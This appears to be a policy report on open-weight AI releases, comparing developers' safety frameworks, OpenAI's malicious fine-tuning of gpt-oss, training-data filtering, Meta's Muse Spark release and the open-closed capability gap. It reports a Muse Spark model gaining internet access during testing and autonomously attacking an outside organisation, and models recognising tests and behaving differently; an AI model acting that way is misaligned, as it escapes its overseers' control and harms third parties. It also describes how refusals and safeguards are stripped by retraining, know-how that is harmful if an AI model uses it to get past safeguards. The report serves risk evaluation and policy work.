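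Meta's framework covers only "net new" catastrophes, meaning outcomes that people couldn't bring about at the same scale or cost with existing tools other than general-purpose AI. If a rival releases a model that can help design a weapon, the catastrophe that weapon could cause stays on Meta's list, because the rival's model is itself general-purpose AI.

Meta's method of measurement is less fixed. Meta may run uplift studies, in which some people attempt a task with the new model and a control group attempts it without. The control group can use textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. If one of those is a strong open model, the control group does better and Meta's model appears to add less. A rival's release could therefore lower a model's risk rating even though the definition of a catastrophe hasn't changed.

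OpenAI and Google DeepMind let other companies' releases affect their precautions more directly. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that the reduction wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The clause could plausibly apply to the protection of weights, because it refers to "safeguards" in general and OpenAI uses that word elsewhere in the document to include security controls.

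Google DeepMind asks for less than OpenAI does. It may lower the recommended security if a model's abilities aren't meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker protection, and it may accept security that merely matches what others apply to similar models. The whole industry could therefore settle at the careless developer's level, whereas OpenAI's clause requires a company to always stay somewhat ahead of that developer.

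OpenAI's clause on public models refers to another developer, but Google DeepMind's doesn't exclude Google's own models, so it could apply to a closed Gemini model that is no more capable than a published Gemma. Gemma 4 roughly matches Gemini 2.5 Pro on two sets of hard questions. Those tests don't establish that the two models are equal in dangerous abilities, but if they were, Google could cite its own release as a reason to guard Gemini 2.5 Pro less carefully. Under Google's written rules, then, an open release can undercut the case for security, but only for closed models that the open one has caught up with, which excludes Google's current flagship.

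Relaxing security in this way is reasonable if the aim is to prevent misuse. But step 1 then has to be reworded so that a developer must secure a model in proportion to how much more dangerous it is than the public ones. The new version still allows a company to publish a weak model and guard a strong one. It also means that any given model needs security only temporarily, and that the company has a continuing need for it only if its newest models stay ahead of the public ones.

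Google DeepMind also believes that its recommended security levels will work only if the entire industry adopts them, and that they have limited social value otherwise. That is realistic, since a thief can target the least protected company with a comparable model. But this condition also gives every company a reason to wait for the others.

### What the rules leave open, and who decides

Each step of the argument depends on someone's judgement about whether test results mean that a model has reached a threshold, whether the safeguards are good enough, or how much security is adequate. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective because the science is still developing, and OpenAI treats test scores as one part of a holistic judgement.

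OpenAI gives the fullest account of who makes these decisions. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate then makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without consulting them. The board can reverse a decision, and one of its committees oversees the process.

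At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk set the rating together. One passage of the framework lets either of them approve a model for deployment, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. The director reports to the Chief AI Officer, so the two aren't independent checks on each other.

Google DeepMind leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function", which it doesn't identify. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new SL2+ standard but called the governance section thin and found little external accountability. The other two companies are more specific about who decides. All three may consult external experts, but none needs an outsider's consent to publish a model or choose how well to guard one.

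The companies can also rewrite the rules. Meta dropped "Do not release" six months before it published Muse Spark Open, a change that needed only the approval of its own executives. Both versions allow the release of a model rated moderate or lower, so the change is not evidence that Meta rewrote the rule in order to publish. But a company proves less by following its own framework when it can also change that framework.

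## How do developers check that a model is safe to give away?

The claim that a released model falls below the capability threshold is only as reliable as the tests behind it. A developer that tests carelessly will find almost any model safe, so its distinction between weights to publish and weights to guard will mean very little.

A developer has to test more than the version it plans to publish, because attackers can change it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's own study of gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) criticise the developers of earlier open models, including Gemma and Llama models, for estimating harm from how often the model refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates are a poor guide to what a modified model can do, as one of their tests shows. On long written questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, human experts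 scored about 20%, while the released gpt-oss scored 0% because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained away the refusals and gave the model more practice in biology, it scored higher than the experts.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI uses a method it calls malicious fine-tuning, in which the developer trains its own model to be as dangerous as possible, as an attacker would, and then measures the result. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss extensively but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best in-house training methods, which few real attackers could match.

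OpenAI's researchers first rewarded the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without harming its general abilities. They then trained two specialised versions, one on biology material and searching the web, and the other on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles with a hidden piece of text to find. They left out AI research, the third area in OpenAI's framework, because gpt-oss was far from the High threshold there and a little extra training seemed unlikely to change that.

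The researchers compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3 to determine whether gpt-oss could reach High. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below that threshold, so a retrained gpt-oss that was weaker than o3 should be below it too. The researchers also compared the biology version with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, to see how much the release would add to what was already public. The table combines their results with those in the gpt-oss model card, the safety document that OpenAI published with the weights.

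| Test | Experts' score | Retrained gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on making biological weapons | About 20% | Higher | Lower | About level with all three |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on laboratory knowledge | 63% or 80%, depending on the standard | Between the two | One point higher | Level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Lower | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
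| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Lower | Lower | Clearly above all three |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Not measured | Unknown | Three points lower | Not compared |
| Simulated attacks on a computer network | Not measured | Unknown | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the retrained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a web browser.

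The cybersecurity training achieved almost nothing. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and web access rarely helped. Most failures had general causes, such as running out of time or dropping a promising approach too early. Repeated attempts would help an attacker more. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional puzzles if it had 367 tries at each. That might be practical for someone searching a private copy of some software for flaws, but an intruder on a live network would risk detection long before making that many attempts.

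OpenAI concluded that the release might add a little to the biological help available from open models but wouldn't advance it much. It had evidence that the model was below the High threshold in biology, and it treated ChatGPT agent, a closed model launched a few weeks earlier, as above it. OpenAI's practice in August 2025 therefore fitted the four-step argument well.

The evidence that gpt-oss was weaker than o3 is fairly good, but how far o3 was from the High threshold is less clear. METR (2025), which reviewed the study's method, noted that o3 had beaten the expert standard on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, all except finding errors in published protocols. OpenAI's judgement that neither model was High therefore depended heavily on that one skill. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance but didn't disclose them, so outsiders can't check how close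 either model came.

OpenAI didn't retrain the other open models to be dangerous, so its comparison probably underestimated them and overstated the risk gpt-oss would add. It began with DeepSeek R1-0528 as the main comparison, but Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the tests and were good enough for OpenAI to conclude that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the open frontier. Releasing the same weights a few weeks earlier would have added more risk.

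### What the outside reviewers asked for

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to examine its method before the release. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked urgent. It trained the biology version on more examples of faulty protocols and wrote the test on unpublished protocols so that no model could have seen the answers online. It also separated questions a model refused from ones it couldn't answer, and stated more clearly what kind of attacker it had in mind.

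One of the urgent recommendations OpenAI rejected concerned marginal risk. A reviewer wanted it to estimate how well an attacker would do by using a stronger closed model until it refused, then turning to the open model for the rest. OpenAI replied that this would reveal little because closed models hardly ever refused its test questions, most of which are harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. That is a fair point about those questions, but it leaves the combined risk unmeasured. A weak open model could matter more than its own scores suggest if it supplies the one step that closed models refuse.

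METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations. It judged that OpenAI had carried out five of its six urgent recommendations and partly addressed the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for a High rating. OpenAI ran only two of the six additional tests METR proposed. It had limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. The reviewers' first material came from a retrained version of o4-mini, not gpt-oss. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI approval over its published account. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to differences between drafts of the study, though METR says its conclusions stayed the same.

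METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights, so its review supports the quality of the test more than the decision to release them. OpenAI also invited the public to look for faults through a $500,000 contest, but the contest concerned the smaller model and opened on the day of the release (Infosecurity Magazine, 2025). Entrants' findings could help make later models safer, but the gpt-oss weights were already public.

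### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Developers use malicious fine-tuning to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make a model. They can also try to reduce that danger by removing hazardous material from the data before training.

The main experiment is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had filtered text related to biological threats. The filter flagged documents containing telltale terms, then checked those documents more closely. To simulate an attack, the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of text they had removed. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, far more than models with defences added after training, and they did no worse than the unfiltered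 models on unrelated tasks.

The filter also needed little computing power. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts the amount at less than 1% of what was used to train the model, although the filter also removed many harmless documents. Its main weakness is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that it is given. An attacker who has the right documents, or a search tool that finds them, can get around much of the protection.

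OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It reused a filter from an earlier model and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. To test the effect, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which has similar general abilities but had no such cut. After they removed the refusals from both, the two models did about equally well on biology tests. Halving a dataset may be too mild, since the remaining half could cover many of the same facts. Casper and colleagues take the contrast with *Deep Ignorance* as a sign that the results of filtering depend on how a developer does it. They add that developers often don't report how much they removed, which makes comparison difficult.

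Casper and colleagues report that filtering has worked for whole fields of science but not for narrow topics or for general tendencies such as toxic language. They leave open whether it can work in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need largely the same knowledge. It is also unclear whether bigger models need stricter filters, since they may learn more from a few stray documents.

The alternatives that developers can apply after training are weaker. One is "unlearning", which tries to make a finished model forget hazardous knowledge. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which attackers recovered that knowledge by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) stripped the safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion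 parameters. Removing the safeguards increased dangerous ability more in larger models.

If filtering works at full scale, it would give developers a much better answer to the charge of inconsistency. A company could publish a model that was nearly as good as its closed one at most things but lacked its knowledge of biological weapons, so the secured weights would hold a specific ability that the public ones did not. Tse and colleagues describe newer research that aims at this more directly by confining selected abilities to separate modules during training, so that the developer can withhold those modules when it publishes the rest. So far it has worked only in small models. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a statement by another American AI company, Thinking Machines, describes research into whether dangerous abilities can be separated from general intelligence at all.

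Google's public description of its filtering for Gemma 4 is brief. The chipmaker NVIDIA, which also distributes the model, lists the training data as filtered for child sexual abuse material, sensitive data, quality and safety, and the nature of the test data as undisclosed. An outsider can't tell from these descriptions how much hazardous biology the filtering removed, or how dangerous Gemma 4 would become after the kind of retraining OpenAI tried on gpt-oss.

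OpenAI considered gpt-oss safer to release partly because it handles only text, which limits its use in a laboratory, where people need help with what they see. Google can't make the same argument for Gemma 4, which also accepts images, according to Google DeepMind's model documentation, *Gemma 4 31B*. Gemma 4's estimated one-year lag behind Gemini doesn't settle whether it is safe to release, because the estimate comes from general question sets.

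### Why a model that passes may not stay safe

A test before release measures what an attacker can do with the model using the tools available at the time, but the weights stay public indefinitely. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a later attacker could do better than they did in several ways. Their training sets were small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model fairly simple tools, and other researchers have got better results by having several models plan a task and divide it up. They also didn't try adding back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data.

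An attacker may not need to modify the model themselves, either. METR pointed out that a biology start-up could retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate reasons and publish the result, which others could then misuse. OpenAI had excluded that case from the review. Tse and colleagues make a similar point about deliberate misuse, since one skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and repost the unsafe version for anyone to download. A test of what an unskilled person could do with the original weights would miss both possibilities. Zhang therefore wants developers to specify the attacker before testing, including their skills, money, organisation and time, much as medical researchers register a trial's plan in advance.

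A good reply to much of this is that OpenAI's hypothetical attacker was already richer and better equipped than most real ones, and that newer open models soon overtake an old one. In August 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks without help. By October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. A criminal who can download GLM 5.3 has little reason to spend millions improving gpt-oss.

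But under this reply, small increases in risk can add up over a series of releases. Suppose the best open model is 20 points short of a dangerous score on some test, and each new release beats the previous best by two points. The tenth release reaches the dangerous score, even though every developer can truthfully report that its model barely improved on the best open model before it. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves and conclude that developers must consider a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk.

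OpenAI did both for gpt-oss. If OpenAI made the tenth release in the example, its fixed High threshold should catch that release, but its rules can't stop another developer from making it. Wallace and colleagues write that if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open models may reach High, and safe releases will then need new methods.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) examined four families of models, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and gpt-oss, and found that signs of this recognition increased with size. A model that recognises a test could refuse more reliably than it does in ordinary use, or score below its ability. Malicious fine-tuning offers some protection that ordinary refusal tests lack, because it rewards the model for doing well on dangerous tasks and so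 works against any tendency to hold back.

Zhang cites a more general objection from David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The same month, Anthropic acknowledged that even after extensive tests it couldn't confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

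Applied strictly, the objection would also rule out closed models, since their developers rely on the same tests. But releasing weights requires a wider margin of safety, because the developer can't correct a mistake afterwards. The margin for gpt-oss in biology was hard to judge, because a closed model that was only slightly stronger had already outscored experts on most of OpenAI's tests.

### Matching the test to the model

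Few developers test as OpenAI did, and requiring all of them to do so would be wasteful. A small laboratory can't simulate an attacker with millions of dollars, and a model far weaker than those already public hardly needs such a test. Several proposals from 2026 would therefore vary the depth of testing with the model. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open models released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one met all four of the criteria they propose for testing open models, and most met none.

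Tse and colleagues propose basing the amount of testing on how capable a new open model is compared with the best closed ones. A model that surpasses them would need the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring of how people use it. One that matches them would go through standard tests, and one well below them would need only simple checks. For any frontier release, the developer would also test the strongest version that an attacker could produce by tampering with the model.

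*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) recommends that researchers record how informative and how burdensome each test is, because regulators need this information to apply the legal principle of proportionality. Under that principle, a regulator shouldn't demand a burdensome test if a lighter one would be equally effective. Without such records, a company could call a thorough test disproportionate, and a regulator would have little basis for disagreeing.

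A model's distance from the frontier is a sensible guide to its marginal risk but can be a misleading guide to its absolute risk. When OpenAI published gpt-oss, the closed model it used for comparison was below High, so any weaker model was below High too. That reasoning no longer works when the best closed models, such as Astra, may be Critical. An open model could now be far enough behind the frontier to qualify for light testing and still be High. Tse and colleagues guard against this with fixed red lines. Crossing one suspends the release, whatever the closed models can do.

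Tse and colleagues recommend a staged release for models that fall between clearly safe and clearly unacceptable. Their example is GLM-5.3. Z.AI, which helped write their framework, first let selected security partners examine the model, then widened access, and published the weights last. Özcan and colleagues also propose widening access only as a developer demonstrates safety. A staged release gives defenders time to prepare, but the Firefox attacks show that the published model can still have the ability they were preparing for.

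Tse and colleagues also argue that the threshold should be lower for an open model than for a closed one, because publishing the weights removes the filters and gives every kind of attacker access at once. A developer that accepted this would sometimes judge a model safe enough to offer behind filters but too dangerous to publish. It would then have a safety reason to guard weights that fall below the ordinary threshold. The rules of OpenAI, Google and Meta don't clearly provide such a reason.

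## Did Meta's Muse Spark release contradict its security case?

Muse Spark is the hardest case for the developers' defence. In April 2026 Meta concluded that the model was safe to offer with safeguards but high risk without them, and it kept the weights private. Six months later it published the weights of a newer version. The second decision contradicts Meta's earlier reasoning unless the safeguards it relied on in April still work after people download the weights, or the danger has decreased since then.

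### What Meta concluded in April

Meta announced the model in *Introducing Muse Spark* on 8 April and dated its full safety report 28 April. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rated the model high risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. Meta couldn't rule out that the model would substantially help a small group with modest skills get through difficult laboratory work, or help well-resourced experts produce a more destructive agent at scale. The model scored well above human experts on some tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Meta also found direct evidence of abilities that could help people acquire, produce or release such agents.

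Meta rated the risk with safeguards in place as moderate or lower. It relied on refusals, on tools that detect and deter persistent misuse, and on monitoring how users behave over long periods. The last two don't apply to someone who downloads the weights. The refusals are at least partly built into the weights, but Meta measured them on the complete service. That service refused 98% of the requests in BioTIER, well above the 80% that Meta's framework gives as an illustrative minimum.

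Meta didn't test malicious fine-tuning, because it assumed "a user without access to model weights". It did test a "helpful-only" version that had no alignment training, which gives some idea of what an attacker could get by removing the refusals. But an attacker with the weights could also train the model on biology, as OpenAI did when it tested gpt-oss.

The rating of moderate or lower would not have covered what a thief could do with stolen weights, so weight security was part of Meta's safety case in April.

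Meta's account of how it protected the weights takes up less than a page. The company keeps a central inventory of its weights, gives each saved version a sensitivity score, and applies stricter controls to versions with higher scores. It limits who can read or change the files, watches continuously for theft and tampering, and has staff who study likely attackers. Meta doesn't say which class of attacker these measures should stop, and it doesn't name a RAND security level. Its public case for security was therefore modest, and did not commit the company to guarding any given model forever.

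Meta believed that Muse Spark might help a well-resourced group develop a biological weapon with new properties. But its April assessment covered only its own products, and it put off a full study of this risk until a future deployment called for one.

### From closed to open in six months

Later versions were no less dangerous without safeguards. In June, Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) judged the same safeguards adequate for a version with extended reasoning. In July, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) kept the high risk rating for chemistry and biology. It did not add a second high rating, but said Meta could no longer rule out that the model was high risk for cyberattacks.

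Version 1.1 solved 92.9% of the hacking puzzles in a test called Cybench, up from 65.4% for the April model. But it scored below 1% on two harder tests, ExploitGym and CyScenarioBench, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 14.8% and 26%. Meta again used safeguards to reduce the remaining risk to moderate or lower. It designed some of them for outside developers, who could now build on the model through an interface.

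On 5 August Meta launched version 1.2, which powered its new programming tool, Muse Code (Campbell, 2026). The same day, Meta disclosed that version 1.1 had broken into an outside organisation during testing. In a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) said the model had gained internet access during cybersecurity tests and carried out the attack autonomously. The senator questioned how Meta contains its models and how it authorises reduced guardrails for tests.

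Meta also changed course on openness that month. It published the small model Muse Glimmer, and Wang announced that it was preparing to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Before releasing them, Meta moved its closed models further ahead. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) announced a successor on 2 September, and Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced the company's most capable models on 12 October. Muse Spark Open came out three days later.

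Lambert was right that the open model is version 1.2 with more safety training. Meta's engineers had already described it that way on release day in *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post on the website of PyTorch, the software developers use to train and adapt such models. Meta had therefore offered 1.2 as a closed model for ten weeks before publishing the weights of a modified version.

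The engineers also disclosed that the open model and the closed Muse Spark 1.3 share a base model, which is the model produced by pretraining, before any later training. Someone who stole 1.3's weights would now gain mainly the later training that sets it apart from the open model. The release therefore made it less worthwhile to steal at least one set of weights that Meta still guards.

### The safety evidence for the open models

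Meta published fairly detailed evidence for Muse Glimmer. Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a copy of Meta's model card, lists ratings of moderate or lower for all three areas in Meta's framework. Meta tested the model directly in one area, chemistry and biology. It inferred the other two ratings because Glimmer is weaker than the original Muse Spark, which it had already rated moderate or lower in those areas. Meta's framework covers only frontier models, so Meta didn't strictly have to rate Glimmer.

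Meta's argument was partly about marginal risk. Glimmer did about as well as other open models of its size and worse than larger ones, so Meta thought it unlikely to make new threats possible. Meta describes no attempt to retrain Glimmer for dangerous tasks, but this gap is fairly minor for a small model with many comparable models. Publishing Glimmer while guarding Muse Spark is consistent with the four-step argument.

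Meta has provided less evidence for Muse Spark Open, although the model needed more. In the release announcement, Meta reported strong safeguards across the risk categories it had measured and referred readers to the model card for detailed results. The announcement included no rating for the model without safeguards and no mention of a test with the safeguards trained away.

Meta also promised a full evaluation report "soon", but seven weeks later, in early December, it did not appear to have published one. By contrast, it dated its report on version 1.1 the day that model launched. In April, Meta had also committed to providing additional reports if it released versions with a different risk profile. A version with open weights surely has a different risk profile, because anyone can alter it.

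### Why the release might be consistent

One defence is that most of the protection was already in the weights. In April, Meta tested how well the model resisted cyber misuse, both alone and as part of the complete service. Attackers succeeded in 9.0% of attempts against the model alone and 8.2% against the service, so the extra filters added little protection on that test.

Version 1.1 was much more robust than the original Muse Spark. On StrongREJECT v2, which measures how often attackers can trick a model into breaking content rules, their success rate fell from 25.2% to 0.5%. Meta then trained version 1.2 further to resist misuse without external guardrails.

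Meta also attributed the April model's refusals partly to filtered training data. Filtering should hold up better than trained refusals once people can download a model. But a model that outscores experts in biology has evidently kept much of the relevant knowledge, so filtering can explain only part of the refusals.

The other defence is that stronger open models, such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, had appeared by October. Meta's own tests suggest that Kimi K3 also closely matched Muse Spark in the area that had worried the company most. The table combines scores from Meta's April and July reports and the Glimmer model card.

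| Test (% correct) | Muse Spark, April | Muse Spark 1.1, July | Kimi K3 (open) | Muse Glimmer (open) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical molecular biology | 54.4 | 53.2 | 58.9 | 41.5 |
| Practical work with human pathogens | 55.7 | 61.9 | 59.6 | 52.3 |
| Practical virology | 49.7 | 52.0 | 48.0 | 37.0 |
| Hazardous biology, concepts | 88.4 | 89.0 | 89.1 | 86.5 |
| Hazardous chemistry, concepts | 85.6 | 87.0 | 84.2 | 75.2 |
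| Laboratory protocols | 87.3 | 88.0 | 81.9 | 80.2 |

Kimi K3 beat the April model on three of the six tests and lost on the other three. Small differences mean little, because Meta's scores for one unchanged model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, moved by up to 2.3 points on these tests between the two reports, so Kimi K3 and the April model were about level. Version 1.1 was slightly better than Kimi K3 overall. It was clearly ahead in virology, chemistry and laboratory protocols but clearly behind in molecular biology.

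If version 1.2 was similar to 1.1, someone planning a biological attack in October had little reason to prefer it to Kimi K3. For cyberattacks, GLM-5.3 was already available and had produced working attacks on Firefox. On this view, Meta's security served its purpose by keeping the weights private until Meta had strengthened the refusals and publishing the weights would add little to what attackers could already do.

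This defence implies that preventing misuse was a poor reason to guard the weights of version 1.2, even at launch. Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, about three weeks before Meta launched 1.2. If Kimi K3 made it harmless to publish 1.2 in October, it also made the theft of 1.2 nearly harmless from the day it launched. Meta could still have had commercial reasons to guard the weights.

The presence of strong open models doesn't easily explain why Meta's judgement changed, either. In its April assessment, Meta tested Muse Spark and three unnamed open models on the practical obstacles that usually stop would-be attackers. The best open model matched Muse Spark's 92% on carrying out an operation. It scored higher than Muse Spark on biological threats (56.3% against 50%) and lower on chemical threats (53.3% against 66.7%). Meta still rated Muse Spark high risk in April despite this nearly equal open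 model, so either its method changed by October or the new safety training made the difference.

### Why it might not be

Several of the safeguards that Meta counted in April, including monitoring and the ability to repair faults, work only while Meta runs the model. An outside team found a handful of ways around the refusals before the April launch. Meta fixed most of them in its assistant, but it can't make such fixes in downloaded copies. Other companies also redistribute the model. Unsloth, for example, offers *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, a version converted to run on users' own machines.

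Additional safety training is a poor substitute for that control. Meta's published figures on tricks and jailbreaks cover attackers who can only type requests, but anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model. Meta also made retraining easier. On release day, the PyTorch team announced ready-made support for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on Muse Spark Open. Most users of those tools are legitimate, and a skilled attacker could manage without them. But OpenAI used reinforcement learning to remove gpt-oss's refusals, so Meta had good reason to test the same attack on its own model.

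Meta's advice to users points to the same weakness. In the model card, which Lambert quotes, Meta recommends running Muse Spark Open inside a larger system with additional guardrails. A hospital or a software company may well do so, but someone who wants the model for an attack will ignore the advice.

The case against Meta is stronger because the risk before safeguards had grown since April. By July Meta couldn't rule out a high rating in cybersecurity as well, and the weights it published came from an even later version, built for coding and long tasks. The break-in that Meta disclosed in August shows that a model from this family could attack a real organisation without being told to. But one incident is weak evidence of how well it would do against a prepared defender, and version 1.1's scores below 1% on the harder tests suggest that it was still a limited attacker.

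In April, Meta put off a study of new biological weapons, which concerns highly skilled groups with extensive resources. Such groups are among those best able to run and retrain an 816-billion-parameter model, and publishing the weights gave them access that no monitoring could limit. This release called for that study at least as much as any other deployment, yet Meta didn't mention the subject in its announcement.

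Critics' argument from evaluation awareness is weaker. The testing organisation Apollo Research found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model it had examined, so the model may have behaved well partly because it knew it was being tested. Meta found that this recognition affected behaviour in three of 20 evaluations, but none of the three concerned dangerous abilities. On Meta's own tests of those abilities, the model almost never mentioned that it might be in a test.

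Meta's announcement gives little evidence that the new safeguards can replace the old ones. The argument from Kimi K3 is better, at least for biology, but accepting it removes much of the reason for guarding version 1.2.

### What would settle the question

The full evaluation report would be the most useful document if it includes scores for Muse Spark Open after Meta tried to make it dangerous. The model card's detailed results could do the same. If the April framework's rule on testing retrained versions before an open release still applied in October, Meta should already have these scores.

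The newer Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework also matters, especially its thresholds for release. If the threshold is based on absolute danger, the release would mean that Meta thinks its safety training works. If it depends on what other open models can do, Meta may have released a model that it would still rate high risk when considered on its own. An evaluation of version 1.2 from before the extra safety training would help separate the effect of the training from that of any change in the rules.

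Outsiders have the weights, so they could repeat OpenAI's worst-case test on Muse Spark Open without waiting for Meta. Retraining Kimi K3 in the same way would avoid the main flaw in OpenAI's comparison. If the retrained Meta model stayed far below version 1.1 in biology, the safety training would have reduced the danger, and the release would be consistent with April's reasoning. If it regained its biology abilities but did no better than the retrained Kimi K3, Meta could defend the release only by pointing to what others had already published. A clear lead over Kimi K3 would mean that Meta released in October much of what it had been protecting in April.

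## How much capability would a thief gain, and for how long?

Someone who stole the best closed model in 2026 would have been roughly two to seven months ahead of anyone relying on open weights, depending on the test. This lead is the open-closed gap, or how many months the best open-weight model from any developer trails the best closed one. Because a thief can download any developer's open weights, the value of a theft depends on this gap rather than on the release lag, which compares only one company's own models.

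### How far behind the open models are

Epoch AI measures the gap with an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which that model would have been roughly level with the best closed one. The lag averaged four months, and the difference in score averaged eight points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

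"Roughly level" is a generous standard. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model's score to be higher outright, the lag grew to six months. Epoch also thinks its method may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. Their developers may be tuning them more heavily to the public tests.

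A general index may also be a poor guide to the abilities a thief wants. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of how far open models lag behind the frontier in cyberattacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI used 70 short hacking tasks, the hardest of which require more than ten years' experience. It also used longer simulated attacks, including a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

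AISI tested only two open models for this estimate, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and made no special effort to maximize their performance. Its simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The estimate came too early to show whether open models would match the sudden improvement in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026.

Mozilla estimated that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, by fitting a trend to METR's measurements of the longest tasks that models can complete half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. The task length for closed models doubled every 5.5 months, so the best closed model could handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as the best open one. According to Mozilla, both kinds of model can do tasks of under eight hours, and neither can do tasks of more than twelve. By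 that account, a thief would gain the ability to automate work that takes a person between eight and twelve hours.

In Mozilla's calculation, which it calls a simplified reproduction, the task length for open models doubled every 3.9 months. If the trends for open and closed models both continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but the trend is a weak basis for forecasts. Epoch AI's figures point slightly the other way, since it had found an average lag of only three months for the period before November 2025.

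A more recent estimate of the lag is much shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used another composite index and compared each open model with the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights came out on 4 November, was 64 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December.

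### Why the estimates differ

Z.AI released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Several groups tested it, including CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, and their results show how much the choice of test matters. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives another estimate, using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

| Who measured | What they measured | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Approximate lag |
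|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | General ability | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| CAISI | Cyber ability | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The two estimates of general ability differ by more than two months because they use different benchmarks. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was further behind on long attacks than on short tasks. AISI treats the long-attack result as weaker evidence because it had fewer long attacks to test and couldn't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or persistence. But if the wider gap on long attacks is real, short tests understate what a thief would gain, since a serious attack has many steps.

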